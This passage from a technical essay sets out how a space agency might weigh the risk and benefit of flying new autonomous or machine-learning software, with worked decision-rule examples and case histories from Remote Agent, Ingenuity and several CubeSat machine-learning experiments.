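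Richard Feynman estimated the Shuttle's risk from records of past failures. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. Allowing for early problems with new designs, he thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, and perhaps a little under 1 in 100 with special care. For the Shuttle's main engines he used running time. They had run for about 250,000 seconds, equivalent to 500 missions for a single engine, with perhaps 16 serious failures, only three of them in the second half. He guessed that there would be at least one more unexpected failure in the next 250,000 seconds, which gives a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission before adding the known problems. The engine's manufacturer estimated the total risk at 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300, and NASA's management at 1 in 100,000.

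Modern risk analysis is better than earlier methods, but it still tends to underestimate risk. An analyst lists the ways a system can fail, estimates the probability of each and adds them up, so any failure left off the list counts as zero. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett estimate in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* that the true risk just before the Challenger flight was about five times what a detailed analysis would have shown at the time. In their view, both Shuttle accidents came from hazards that engineers knew about but wrongly thought unlikely, namely that seals could fail in the cold and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter.

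New designs suffer most from such errors. Benjamin and colleagues count 21 failures in the first five launches of 15 rocket families, or 28 per cent, against a long-run rate of about 7 per cent. They suggest enlarging a calculated probability of loss according to how the system came about:

| Kind of system | Multiply the calculated risk by |
|---|---|
| At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with the risk levelled off | 1 |
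| New system, little time pressure, no significantly new technology | about 2 |
| New technology or a new use of it, under significant time pressure, but with safety put before cost and schedule | about 3 |
| The same, with cost or schedule given at least equal priority and a hierarchical management | about 5 |
| Extreme time pressure, with technology well beyond what the designers know | up to 10 |

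These multipliers come mostly from rockets, with some support from nuclear reactors and other machinery, so applying them to one piece of software on a probe is a guess. The guess is useful because it can reverse a decision. If a team calculates that q is 1 per cent for the example mission, with L at $2,000 million, adopting the program gains $52 million on average. If the true q is five times higher, adopting it loses $60 million. The person who estimates q should therefore not be someone who wants the technique to fly or who would be blamed if it failed. The estimate also needs evidence, since a claim of 1 in 10,000 means little without thousands of relevant trouble-free runs.

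### Estimating the gain

Engineers at JPL have measured some of the time lost to caution on Curiosity, the rover that landed on Mars in August 2012. Curiosity follows a fixed schedule, as Perseverance did before its planner took over. Its operators cannot predict exactly how long a drive or a photograph will take, because the ground, light and temperature vary. They therefore assume a generous duration, add a margin and reserve time for cleaning up if the margin runs out. Parjan and Gaines report in *In OBP We Trust* that Curiosity's planned activities under-ran by 28 per cent on average.

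This figure varies with the method. *Embedding a Scheduler in Execution for a Planetary Rover* (Chi, Chien and colleagues, 2018) fitted a statistical model to the planned and actual durations of Curiosity's activities, and in that model activities finish 32 per cent early. The case study behind it, *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2016), followed three of the rover's science campaigns day by day. It estimated that the rover had enough spare energy and idle waking time for 72, 62 and 70 more hours of work in the three campaigns, or about three hours a day over the 67 Martian days.

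A value of g = 0.28 would be much too high for the rule, and so would 0.39, the gain from filling all the slack with the same kind of work (1/0.72 = 1.39 times as much). Gaines and colleagues found that the largest limit on the rover was waiting for people on Earth. After a drive, scientists need to see the new surroundings before they can choose a rock to study. *A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2017) reports that the team had to restrict the rover's activities on 41 per cent of the mission's days because data reached Earth too late for the next plan. Software that reclaims idle minutes cannot do much about these delays. The campaigns also left out winter, when heating takes more of the rover's energy, and the work of drilling samples.

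Perseverance gives a better idea of the gain because its onboard planner does reclaim idle time. Chien reports an informal analysis of more than 300 Martian days on which operators marked some activities as optional, to run only if resources were left over. About 96 per cent of the optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7 per cent to the planned work. They were presumably less important than the other activities, so they may have added less than 7.7 per cent to the mission's value. But Chien thinks the planner helps more by sparing the rover whole days of recharging, though he gives no figure for this.

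In the worked example, with no wider harm, a gain of 28 per cent would justify a q of 21 per cent, and a gain of 7.7 per cent would justify only 6.1 per cent. So a team that mistakes slack for lost science could accept more than three times as much risk as it should. The 28 per cent figure still shows that a cautious plan gives something up every day, and it gives a rough upper limit on what better timing alone could recover.

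The gain, g, should also account for small failures. If Dustwatch's software wrongly discards a storm picture, that loss reduces g. Only the chance of disabling the spacecraft belongs in q, because including every software error there would make nearly any program look unacceptable.

### Estimating value, cost and wider harm

V has no market price, because nobody sells maps of Mars. An agency that knowingly spends $1,000 million on a mission with a 90 per cent chance of success must think success is worth at least about $1,100 million. After launch, the money already spent is irrelevant, and V is the value of what the spacecraft can still deliver. V enters the rule only through C/V and L/V, so for a cheap technique with little wider harm, even a large error in V barely changes the answer.

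Measuring V by the amount of data is a subtler mistake. The first close pictures of an unexplored moon are worth far more than the next hundred, so 10 per cent more pictures may be worth 2 per cent more to science. With V at 2 per cent, the example's break-even is about 0.9 per cent, even if L is zero.

Costs usually turn out higher than the estimate. Benjamin and colleagues cite Apollo, the Shuttle, Hubble and the James Webb Space Telescope, whose costs grew to between three and nearly five times the original figure. They picked famous overruns, but they also cite a JPL analysis of 34 NASA missions that found underestimates in projects of every size. For software, much of C is testing. While Perseverance's planner recalculates the schedule, it needs a short protected period in which no newly scheduled activities may start. Chien's team developed a way to predict the calculation time and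 adjust the period to match, but decided that the gain was not worth the extra code and testing, and flew a fixed period instead.

L is the hardest input to estimate. According to Hamlin, Canga and colleagues in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, losing a Shuttle means losing a national asset, national confidence and pride, and, most importantly, human life. For a robotic mission, the asset is already in V, so including it in L would count it twice. Confidence belongs in L, but how much of it the agency loses depends partly on what it promised. The Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* reports that NASA assured the public in 1981 that the Shuttle was as safe as a Boeing 747, and that this misplaced confidence worsened the loss of public trust after Challenger. An agency can therefore reduce L by stating the risk openly before launch,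 for example by flying the mission as Class D.

When a team cannot estimate L, it can run the rule backwards. Suppose a reviewer rejects the example program although everyone agrees that q is about 3 per cent. Solving for L gives

L = V × [(g − C/(pV))/q − (1 + g)] = $1,000m × (0.0889/0.03 − 1.10) ≈ $1,860 million

The reviewer must therefore believe that a failure would cause almost $1.9 billion of harm beyond the mission. That may be right, but the reviewer now has to name the programmes that would suffer.

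### Risk aversion is different from a large L

A risk-averse person prefers a safer option even when a riskier one is better on average, after counting every consequence. The decision rule does not include risk aversion. It may reject a technique because L, the loss from a failure, is large, but the size of L is a factual claim that evidence can support or undermine, such as how long a failure would delay particular missions or how much funding it would cost. Risk aversion is a preference, so no evidence could show it to be mistaken.

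People confuse the two because both lead to refusals. In the example with L at $2,000 million and q at 2 per cent, adopting the program raises the chance of failure from 10 to 11.8 per cent but is still worth $24 million on average, even after counting the wider harm. An agency that refuses because the failure would be terrible has counted that harm twice, unless it has discovered some further harm.

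*Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Abdin, October 2026) shows how much a mission loses through risk aversion alone. It simulates a spacecraft that has 25 days to inspect objects in low Earth orbit. The spacecraft starts beside one of five targets and can visit up to four others, though it seldom has time for all of them. Each inspection is worth between 1 and 4 points. Some targets are risky, for example because they are tumbling. Successfully inspecting a risky target earns 2.5 extra points, but the inspection has a 15 per cent chance of failing, and a failure loses 8 points. For a target worth 2.5 points, a risky inspection averages 0.85 × 5 − 0.15 × 8 = 3.05 points, compared with 2.5 for a safe one.

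Abdin trained planning software by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The software learned the whole spread of possible scores for each choice, as well as the average. It then picked the choice with the highest average minus a penalty for spread. Raising the penalty made it more risk averse, while the spacecraft, the targets and the scoring stayed the same. The results are averages from three training runs, each tested on the same 4,000 simulated campaigns:

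| Planner | Average score | Chance of a "mission loss" | Targets inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 7.01 | 13.1% | 2.47 |
| No penalty for spread | 8.96 | 12.9% | 2.99 |
| Small penalty | 7.84 | 10.0% | 2.77 |
| Large penalty | 6.66 | 7.5% | 2.52 |

A "mission loss" here means a total score below zero, so the spacecraft may well be intact. The most cautious planner cut the chance of a mission loss from 12.9 to 7.5 per cent but reduced the average score by about a quarter, to below that of random choice.

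The score already subtracts 8 points for every failure, so the quarter of the score lost to caution already takes into account the failures avoided. On average, the cautious planner scored 2.30 points lower and lost 0.054 fewer missions. That is about 43 points per loss avoided, or nearly five campaigns at the best planner's average. The cautious planner is worth choosing only if a bad campaign does at least that much harm outside the score, for example by ending the contract. Even then, it would be better to add that harm to the score and retrain the planner, because penalising spread also penalises unusually good results.

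### When a public agency should pay for caution

A household is right to refuse a favourable bet with its home as the stake, because losing the home would hurt far more than winning a second one would help. A public agency can usually bear a loss more easily. Spread over the population of the United States, a $1,000 million loss is about $3 each, too little to change anyone's life much. NASA also flies many missions, so good and bad luck partly cancel out. For ordinary robotic missions, the agency should therefore generally choose the option with the best average outcome, using an honest estimate of L.

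The most serious objection is that this calculation relies too heavily on estimates. Managers have believed failure estimates as low as 1 in 100,000, so a project that wants its new software can surely produce a q low enough to pass. Routinely refusing new techniques is hard to manipulate, but it also rejects safety equipment and techniques with good evidence behind them. Increasing q in proportion to how new and untested the technique is seems better, because it adds the most to the estimated risk of proposals with the least evidence. If nobody can defend any value of q, the sensible response is to get more evidence or give the technique control over less of the mission.

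Some circumstances do justify caution beyond the average:

- **The agency has only one mission.** A small national agency that launches one probe in a decade cannot rely on later successes to make up for a loss. Its single mission is more like the household's home.
- **One fault could destroy several missions.** Spacecraft that carry the same program share its bugs, so their luck does not cancel out.
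- **The harm falls on particular people.** Astronauts are the clearest case. Averaging a small chance of death over millions of taxpayers makes no sense to the crew, and fixed limits suit this better than the rule does.
- **No price is credible.** Contaminating another world might ruin the search for life there permanently, so a fixed limit, like NASA's planetary protection rules, suits this harm better than a figure in L.

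People often give the fear that the whole programme will close as a reason for risk aversion, but the agency can count that risk in L. If a failure has a one-in-five chance of ending a programme worth $5,000 million, that adds $1,000 million to L. The agency should not then add a further penalty for the same fear.

Caution is hardest to defend when it protects the decision-maker. A manager may understandably dread an inquiry, but damage to one person's career does not cost the public $2,000 million. Caution can also accumulate unintentionally. One engineer raises the estimated probability of failure, q, another assumes a large loss, L, and a review board then asks for a comfortable margin, each unaware that the others have allowed for the same danger.

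### What a flight teaches later missions

The rule as it stands counts only the mission that takes the risk. A flight also produces knowledge that later missions can use, and a technique that is a poor bet for one mission can be a good one for the agency. Let M be the value of that knowledge, and suppose that the agency learns something useful whether the technique works or fails. M then offsets the cost:

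q < (g + (M − C)/(pV)) / (1 + g + L/V)

Suppose the example program would also suit two later missions, and each would gain about $50 million from it. M is then $100 million. With L at $2,000 million, the break-even rises from 2.9 to

(0.10 + 90/900) / 3.10 ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 per cent

Because M goes to other projects, headquarters has to put it into the calculation, and probably has to pay some of C as well.

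M is easy to exaggerate. Benjamin and colleagues found that the loss probability of new rockets halved after about 40 flights, as engineers fixed each fault that appeared. At that rate, one flight removes less than 2 per cent of the risk. An agency therefore learns little about the reliability of a device that operates once per mission, such as a parachute, from a single success. It can learn much more in one flight about software that runs constantly. Perseverance's planner had completed 10,688 scheduling cycles by September 2025, according to Chien, though all of them were on one rover in one region of Mars.

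M can also be negative. If the technique fails on a prominent mission, later managers may refuse it for years, even after engineers have fixed the fault. An agency that wants the knowledge should look for a flight where V and L are small, because a failure there loses less and does less damage to the technique's reputation.

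## Proving a technique in flight before a mission depends on it

An agency that cannot defend its estimate of how much a new technique adds to the probability of failure needs more evidence, and some of that evidence can come only from space. Few teams with a single spacecraft want to be the first to fly a technique. Agencies therefore grade the maturity of each technique, to keep immature ones out of missions that would depend on them, and sometimes fund flights solely to test new techniques.

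### The readiness scale

The grades are called technology readiness levels, or TRLs. Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, drew up a seven-level version in 1974. NASA now uses nine levels, and ESA and the US Department of Defense have similar scales. The examples in the last column are about the picture-sorting software of Dustwatch, the hypothetical Mars orbiter.

| TRL | What the team has shown | Example |
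|---|---|---|
| 1 | The basic principle holds | Programs can recognise dust storms in pictures |
| 2 | The principle has a practical use | A proposal to sort pictures on board |
| 3 | The key function works in an experiment | A program sorts old Mars pictures on a desktop computer |
| 4 | The parts work together in a laboratory | The program runs on a copy of the flight computer |
| 5 | The parts work in a relevant environment | It copes with realistic, noisy pictures on flight-like hardware |
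| 6 | A prototype of the system works in a relevant environment | It sorts pictures from a simulated orbit while sharing the computer with other programs |
| 7 | A prototype works in space | Another satellite runs it in orbit |
| 8 | The final system has passed its tests | Dustwatch's own version qualifies for flight |
| 9 | The system has worked in successful mission operations | It sorts pictures throughout the primary mission |

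NASA usually expects new technology to reach TRL 6 by the preliminary design review, shortly before the cost commitment at gate C. A team that is still inventing part of its spacecraft cannot estimate the cost with much confidence.

A project can meet the TRL 6 rule with a technique that has never flown, because the rule only requires testing in a relevant environment, one that reproduces the conditions that matter most to the technique. Engineers can often create these conditions on the ground with vacuum chambers, vibration tables and simulators.

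A technology readiness level (TRL) shows what kind of test a technique has passed, but not how many times or by what margin, so two devices at TRL 6 can have very different chances of failure. For machine-learning software, the relevant environment also has to include the kind of data the software will process on the mission. A network that classifies old pictures correctly may misclassify pictures from a new camera, even if the computer, temperature and vibration all match those in the test.

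### How heritage misleads

A technology readiness level (TRL) applies to a technique in a particular use. Under NASA's systems engineering guidance, a flight-proven device that moves to a different spacecraft design and environment drops to TRL 5 until new tests show that it still works. Project teams have often relied on a device's flight history more than this guidance supports.

*Heritage and Advanced Technology Systems Engineering Lessons Learned* (Barley, Newhouse and Clardy, 2010) reports on a NASA study of cost overruns and delays in five missions. In four of the five, optimistic assumptions about inherited hardware and software, or about the readiness of new technology, drove the overruns and delays. The overruns did not come from hurdles that needed significant new technology. Teams had generally misjudged how an inherited system would behave in the new spacecraft and its environment,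 or had too little experience of developing it. Some had also underestimated how much of the rest of the spacecraft they would have to change to use a new technology.

According to Barley and colleagues, the projects' own checks seemed to catch unworkable technology and protect the missions' final success, but too late to protect the budget. The study covers only five missions, so it cannot show how often heritage saves money. It does show a bias in how teams compare options. A team that treats the old design as free and safe will overstate the cost and risk of replacing it.

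NASA may also have lost Mars Observer by trusting too much in designs already proven in flight. The spacecraft borrowed heavily from satellites built for Earth orbit, and it fell silent in August 1993, three days before it was due to go into orbit around Mars. Investigators could not be certain why, but they thought it most likely that propellant had seeped past valves during the eleven-month cruise, then reacted in the pipes when the spacecraft pressurised its tanks. A satellite in Earth orbit normally pressurises its tanks within days of launch, so propellant has little time to seep past the valves.

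Reused software also contains assumptions from its original use. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about forty seconds into its flight in June 1996 because guidance software from Ariane 4 produced a number too large for the space its programmers had allotted. The number depended on horizontal speed, which was too low on Ariane 4's flight path for the number to grow that large.

### The gap before the first user

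A new technique can usually get to about TRL 5 or 6 on a research budget. The next step, a flight, costs far more, and managers with flights to offer tend to want technology that has already flown.

NASA's planetary science division tried to close this gap with incentives. Anderson, Sandifer and colleagues (2014), in *Planetary Science Technology Infusion Study*, list what it offered teams in two mission competitions, New Frontiers in 2009 and Discovery in 2010:

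| Technology | Competition | Incentive | Proposals using it | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEXT, an ion engine | New Frontiers | $15m | 2 | 0 |
| NEXT | Discovery | $19m | 3 | 0 |
| Aerocapture, braking into orbit through a planet's atmosphere | Discovery | $10m for the heat shield, $20m for the manoeuvre | 2, heat shield only | 0 |
| AMBR, a chemical engine | Both | $5m | 0 | 0 |
| ASRG, a nuclear-powered generator | Discovery | Free hardware | 6, of which 2 reached the second round | 0 |

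After more than 13 years of investment, the two competitions had not put any of these technologies on a funded mission.

The sums were small compared with the risk. For the $1,000 million mission in the previous section, $15 million raises the break-even failure probability by 1.5 percentage points if a failure harms nothing else (15/900 ÷ 1.10), and by only half a point if a failure would cause $2,000 million of wider harm (15/900 ÷ 3.10). A team also risks losing the mission altogether if reviewers mark down an unflown engine.

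Still, the table is weaker evidence of prejudice than it looks. Discovery received 28 proposals for one mission in 2010, so most technologies would have gone unselected whatever reviewers thought of them. Two of the three finalists used the ASRG, which suggests that free hardware attracted good teams and that reviewers were willing to consider it. Anderson and colleagues also worked for the programmes that developed these technologies, and only 11 organisations answered their request for views.

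The NEXT ion engine finally flew in November 2021 on DART, a spacecraft that NASA deliberately crashed into an asteroid. The basic idea of a technology demonstration is to fly new hardware on a mission that does not need it, and DART's chemical thrusters could do the whole job alone. Engineers shut the ion engine down after about two hours because of unexpected currents in the spacecraft's electrical system, and DART still hit its target.

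An agency can use the decision rule to value this arrangement in dollars. Suppose the program in the worked example, with L at $2,000 million, has an even chance of containing a hidden design fault, and q is 1 per cent without the fault and 6 per cent with it. The average q is then 3.5 per cent, so adopting the program would lose about $18 million on average, and the mission should not use it.

Now suppose a cheap flight elsewhere would certainly expose any fault. Half the time it finds one and the mission declines the program; otherwise, the mission adopts the program and gains about $52 million. The demonstration is therefore worth about $26 million to this mission (before subtracting the cost of the flight), and more if later missions want the same program.

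### Remote Agent takes over Deep Space 1

NASA's New Millennium Program paid for flights of this kind until it ended in 2007. Its first spacecraft, Deep Space 1, launched in October 1998 to try out twelve technologies, including an ion engine. Another was Remote Agent, which *Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) lists as the first AI system to take control of a spacecraft. Engineers had planned for it to run Deep Space 1 throughout the mission. In 1997, with time running short, they instead adapted conventional flight software from the Mars Pathfinder lander and kept Remote Agent as an experiment lasting a few days.

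Controllers gave Remote Agent goals, such as running the engine for a certain share of the time and photographing asteroids for navigation, instead of the usual list of timed commands. A planner turned the goals into a schedule, and an executive broke each step of the schedule into commands. A third part, Livingstone, compared sensor readings with a model of how the equipment should behave to diagnose failures and suggest repairs. Engineers wrote all of the models by hand, and nothing in the system learned from data. Remote Agent controlled the camera, the ion engine, the spacecraft's orientation and some power switches, while the conventional software remained on standby to take back control.

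The experiment began on 17 May 1999, with Deep Space 1 roughly 100 million km from Earth. Engineers simulated a camera that was stuck on, and Remote Agent made a new plan in response. The next morning they saw that the ion engine was still thrusting after Remote Agent should have turned it off. The program was running but had stopped issuing the commands in its plan. The team ended the run and returned the spacecraft to its conventional software.

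They found the cause within the day. The executive ran as several threads, which are sequences of instructions that take turns on the processor. A thread could check whether an event had happened, find that it had not, and prepare to pause until it did. If a second thread signaled the event between the check and the pause, the first missed the signal. Each thread then waited indefinitely for the other, a condition called deadlock. The programmers had left out a lock around the check and the pause that would have prevented this.

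In ground tests, the two threads had run together thousands of times without ever executing in the order that caused the failure. Model checking, an exhaustive search through the states a program can reach, had already found a similar mistake in another part of the executive.

The engineers did not send a repair because they had too little time to test one, and an untested change might have caused a worse problem. They thought the deadlock was unlikely to recur during a short run, so they wrote a new six-hour scenario and restarted the same faulty program on 21 May. It handled three more simulated failures by resetting an electronics unit that had stopped responding, recognising a false sensor reading, and switching to a way of steering that did not need a jammed thruster. The experiment met all of its objectives.

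The deadlock made Deep Space 1 thrust gently for some extra hours, and it could have been much more serious if Remote Agent had been the main software. The flight revealed a fault that extensive ground testing had missed, but Remote Agent was in control for only a few days, which is far too short to measure how often such faults occur.

Remote Agent shared NASA's Software of the Year award for 1999, but no later mission flew the whole system. A descendant of its planner helped people on Earth schedule the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity from 2004, and Earth Observing-1 flew different planning software. The ion engine had a more direct successor. It had cut out minutes after its first start in November 1998, and engineers restarted it two weeks later. Dawn, launched in 2007, used three engines of the same type to orbit two bodies in the asteroid belt. Chemical engines could not have done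 this at anything like the same cost, whereas Remote Agent was designed to do work that people on the ground could already do. That probably explains why the engine was used again and the full Remote Agent was not, at least as well as the deadlock does.

### A phone processor on Mars

The Ingenuity helicopter travelled to Mars in 2020 under the Perseverance rover. It weighed 1.8 kg and cost about $80 million to build, around 3 per cent of the cost of the rover's mission. It was meant to show that a rotorcraft could fly in air about one per cent as dense as Earth's. The team planned up to five flights in 30 Martian days, after which the rover would get on with its science. Ken Farley, the rover's project scientist, had opposed taking the helicopter because those days would not advance the mission's scientific goals.

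The rover's main computer uses a RAD750, a processor hardened against radiation. Lupu and colleagues give its speed as 200 MHz, while Chien gives 133 MHz on Perseverance. Ingenuity used a Qualcomm Snapdragon 801, a four-core smartphone processor that can run at over 2,000 MHz. The helicopter needed the speed to work out its own motion from about 30 pictures of the ground every second.

A commercial chip was a reasonable choice for Ingenuity but would have been a poor one for the rover's main computer. Radiation can flip a bit in memory or lock up a chip until someone cycles the power. Each of Ingenuity's flights lasted under three minutes, which left little time for this to happen in flight, and on the ground the helicopter could restart. Its designers also ran the fastest steering calculations on a pair of microcontrollers made for car safety systems, supervised by a radiation-tolerant chip.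 The rover's computer has to work for years, and its permanent failure would end the mission.

Ingenuity's early problems came from software. On 9 April 2021, a rotor test stopped because a timer ran out while the helicopter was switching into flight mode. The team adjusted the command sequence and expected this to work about 85 per cent of the time. They accepted those odds because a failed attempt would leave the helicopter safely on the ground. Ingenuity first flew on 19 April, hovering at three metres. The same fault later delayed the fourth flight by a day. On the sixth flight, the navigation software lost one image and put the wrong time on every later one. The helicopter rocked back and forth but landed within about five metres of its target.

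In July 2022, after the Mars helicopter Ingenuity had made 29 flights, its success led NASA and ESA to include two similar helicopters in their design for bringing Martian rock samples to Earth. That project later stalled over its cost. Ingenuity made 72 flights in all. On the last, in January 2024, it came down over sand with too little texture for its navigation software to follow, and the landing broke its rotor blades.

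The Ingenuity helicopter worked on Mars for nearly three years, which is good evidence that a phone processor can survive there. It is weaker evidence of how often such a chip makes errors, because the helicopter flew for only about two hours in total.

### Machine learning in orbit

Lupu and colleagues trace the first neural network in space to DEMETER, a French satellite launched in 2004 that used one to analyse radio waves. Most of the recent tests have flown on CubeSats, small satellites built from ten-centimetre cubes called units.

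Phi-Sat-1, an ESA CubeSat launched in September 2020, carried a neural network that detected clouds so that the satellite could avoid transmitting pictures too cloudy to be useful. The network ran on a commercial vision chip and worked in orbit. Its mistakes could lose pictures but could not endanger the satellite. Training it was difficult because the camera had never flown, so engineers used pictures from a different satellite, altered to resemble what the new camera would see.

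ESA launched OPS-SAT, a three-unit CubeSat, in December 2019 so that outside teams could upload experiments. It classified images with a neural network and was the first satellite to retrain a model on board with data arriving in flight. A more ambitious project, HOPAS, aimed to let a learned program adjust the commands that steered the satellite. Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* that the surrounding software ran in orbit, but the learned program never controlled anything. So a new technique may not reach a flight test even on a satellite built for experiments.

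Clouds hide the ground from many Earth-observing satellites. JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025) describes a remedy called dynamic targeting, in which a satellite looks ahead and decides where to point. JPL tried it on CogniSAT-6, a commercial CubeSat launched in March 2024. The satellite flies at about 7.5 km per second, which leaves 60 to 90 seconds between looking ahead and passing overhead. In that time it has to take a picture, analyse it, choose a target and turn by 40 to 50 degrees.

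*Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) describes how the hardware made this difficult. CogniSAT-6 has only one camera, so it has to tilt forward for the first picture and swing back for the second. Reading a picture out of the camera could take minutes, so the team considered using only some of the pixels or colours and starting the turn before the analysis had finished. They had hoped to fly early in 2025, but the first test came in mid-July. According to NASA, the satellite completed the process in under 90 seconds without human involvement.

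Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that Abdin used for simulated inspections, can also train a program to steer. On 27 May 2025, engineers at the US Naval Research Laboratory used a program trained this way to fly Astrobee, a free-floating robot inside the International Space Station. In *APIARY International Space Station Astrobee Testing*, Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) say they believe this was the first time reinforcement learning had controlled a free-flying robot in space. They trained the program entirely in simulation and varied the robot's mass distribution so that the program would not depend on exact values. If the program had failed, the robot would still have been inside the station, with astronauts aboard.

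A harder test took place in open space on InnoCube, a three-unit German satellite weighing 4.2 kg. It turns by speeding up or slowing down three small wheels. For *LeLaR* (2025), Djebko, Baumann and colleagues trained a neural network in simulation to command the wheels, and first used it in orbit on 30 October 2025. The satellite took 114 seconds to settle within one degree of its target on every axis, then stayed there for the remaining four and a half minutes of the run.

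The real wheels behaved differently from the simulated ones. After being switched on, a wheel could take up to 20 seconds to respond to commands. At low speeds a wheel sometimes failed to respond, and its speed sensor reading once jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute when nothing had changed. The network handled these problems without retraining, but it took an average of 66 seconds to settle in seven repeated turns, compared with 34 in simulation.

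The learned controller reached the one-degree target in all seven turns, and in all six turns of a more varied set. InnoCube's standard controller reached it in three of the seven and two of the six. This does not show that learned controllers are better. The standard controller had to point the satellite only to within 17 degrees for its most demanding task, and nobody had tuned it for accuracy. The satellite also measured its own pointing with a gyroscope, which senses turning but has no fixed reference such as a star, so a slow drift would not show up in the results. A controller that failed one turn in ten would still complete thirteen in a row about a quarter of the time (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25).

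Lupu and colleagues used a six-unit CubeSat with a heat-sensing camera and a commercial graphics processor. On 8 August 2025 it trained a network in orbit to pick out the Moon, using 40 of its own pictures that people on Earth had labelled. Training took about 13 minutes. The labels came to 172 kilobytes and a finished network to 6.5 megabytes, so training in orbit used far less of the radio link than sending up a new network would have.

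The team then let the network steer the satellite. Software found the Moon in each picture, predicted its movement and commanded the satellite to turn until the Moon was in the centre. The table gives the average distance between the commanded point and the centre of the picture, which was 640 pixels wide.

| Attempt | What changed | Average error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2025 | First attempt | Program crashed |
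| 10 December | Second attempt; motion prediction went astray | 168 |
| 6 January 2026 | Network retrained in December | 200 |
| 9 January | Used the newest picture, not one from a queue of four | 580 |
| 10 January | Two pictures a second instead of one; correction halved; commands smoothed | 177 |
| 26 January | Correction halved again; smoothing removed | 7 |
| 30 January | No change | 14 |

Most of the trouble was in ordinary code. Someone had accidentally set the correction factor to 2, so when the Moon was 10 pixels off centre, the satellite turned by 20 and ended up 10 pixels off on the other side. Each turn multiplies the error by one minus this factor, so a factor of 2 reverses the error without shrinking it, while 0.5 halves it. The pictures were also a few seconds old, so the satellite was correcting for where the Moon had been. Once the team had fixed these problems, the network's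 imperfect outline of the Moon caused only a slight wobble.

Ground testing had also found a power fault that an earlier check had missed. For that check, engineers had made the processor multiply matrices continuously, which uses more power on average than training a neural network. But training draws current in short spikes, and on a ground copy of the hardware the spikes cut the power after about 30 seconds. The team solved the problem by running the processor at a lower power setting.

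Flight tests of learned spacecraft controllers are still rare. Lu and colleagues reviewed 203 papers on reinforcement learning for spacecraft and found three that reported tests in orbit, covering two demonstrations. Another 131 relied mainly on simplified or unspecified simulations. Someone proposing a learned controller can cite plenty of research, but hardly any of it shows how such controllers behave in space.

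### From a small satellite to a flagship

Djebko and colleagues argue that a team could adapt their method to spacecraft other than small satellites by changing the simulation. That is plausible, but the flight evidence is harder to transfer, for much the same reasons that heritage misleads.

The first difficulty is that a test flight's environment can differ greatly from the mission's. A satellite 500 km up still has much of the protection of the Earth's magnetic field, while a probe to Jupiter flies into some of the strongest radiation in the solar system. The Moon-tracking satellite also kept its experimental computer switched off nearly all the time, whereas a flagship's main computer has to run almost continuously for years. The satellite's storage drive ran for about 45 hours in a year, or half of one per cent of the time. Even so, the team estimated from tests in a proton beam that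 the drive had about a 10 per cent chance of failing permanently over two years in low orbit.

A mistake is also more dangerous for some spacecraft than for others. InnoCube has solar panels on all its long sides and collects enough power even while tumbling, so its operators could switch the wheels off if something went wrong. The Moon-tracking satellite can communicate with Earth from any orientation. Parker Solar Probe could not have tumbled safely near the Sun, because it relied on its heat shield.

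The tasks differ as well. A large space telescope has to hold steady to a small fraction of an arcsecond, and there are 3,600 arcseconds in a degree. A big spacecraft also has long, flexible solar panels and sloshing fuel that react to every turn. InnoCube is close to a rigid box, and its controller issued one command per second.

Finally, small satellites in low orbit allow repeated attempts. The Moon-tracking team needed seven runs over about two months, with fixes in between, but a lander or a probe making a single flyby gets only one attempt. The team's success is good evidence that a team can get such a system working over several attempts, but weak evidence that it would work the first time.

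These differences greatly reduce the value of a demonstration. In the earlier example, a test flight that was certain to expose the hidden fault was worth about $26 million to the mission. If the small satellite is so unlike the flagship that it would expose the fault only half the time, a clean flight lowers the chance that the fault exists from one half to one third, and q is still about 2.7 per cent on average. Adopting the program is then barely worthwhile, and the value of the demonstration drops to about $4 million.

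Some flight-test findings apply to other spacecraft better than others. Running a network on a modest flight processor once shows that it can be done. InnoCube's network fits in 105 kilobytes and takes 38 milliseconds per decision on a 40 MHz chip, less than a third of the clock speed that Chien gives for Perseverance. Faults in the surrounding code, such as stale pictures or an overlarge correction, are also worth knowing about on any spacecraft. Failure rates and pointing accuracy depend much more on the particular vehicle.

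A sensible agency would therefore rate a technique proven on a CubeSat at TRL 7 or higher for similar satellites, but perhaps only TRL 5 for a flagship until the team has tested it with the flagship's sensors, motions and radiation exposure. The next demonstration would be more useful on a platform that shares the features most likely to cause trouble. A Class D mission to another planet would test the technique in deep-space radiation and with long radio delays, and losing it would cost far less than losing a flagship. A large spacecraft in its extended mission would test the technique on a vehicle more like a flagship.

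## Limiting what a new technique can control

An agency that cannot get enough evidence about a technique before launch can still fly it by giving it less to control. Suppose a program that recognises dust storms sometimes mistakes bright sand for a storm, or a storm for sand. If it only labels pictures, an analyst loses a few seconds when it makes a mistake. If it deletes pictures, a mistake can destroy the only record of a storm. If it turns the spacecraft to follow what it has found, a mistake might point the camera at the Sun.

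The added failure probability, q, therefore depends on the program's role as well as on the program. It is roughly the chance that the program issues a dangerous command during the mission, times the chance that nothing stops the command, times the chance that the command is fatal. Suppose the new program on the $1,000 million mission from the worked example, with $2,000 million of wider harm, has a 20 per cent chance of issuing a dangerous command, and a quarter of such commands would be fatal. If nothing stops these commands, q is 5 per cent, and adopting the program loses about $60 million on average. A protective layer that stops nine dangerous commands in ten cuts q to 0.5 per cent, even though the program makes as many mistakes as before. Even if that layer costs another $10 million and reduces the gain from 10 to 9 per cent, adopting the program is now worth about $47 million on average.

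### Roles ranked by the worst outcome

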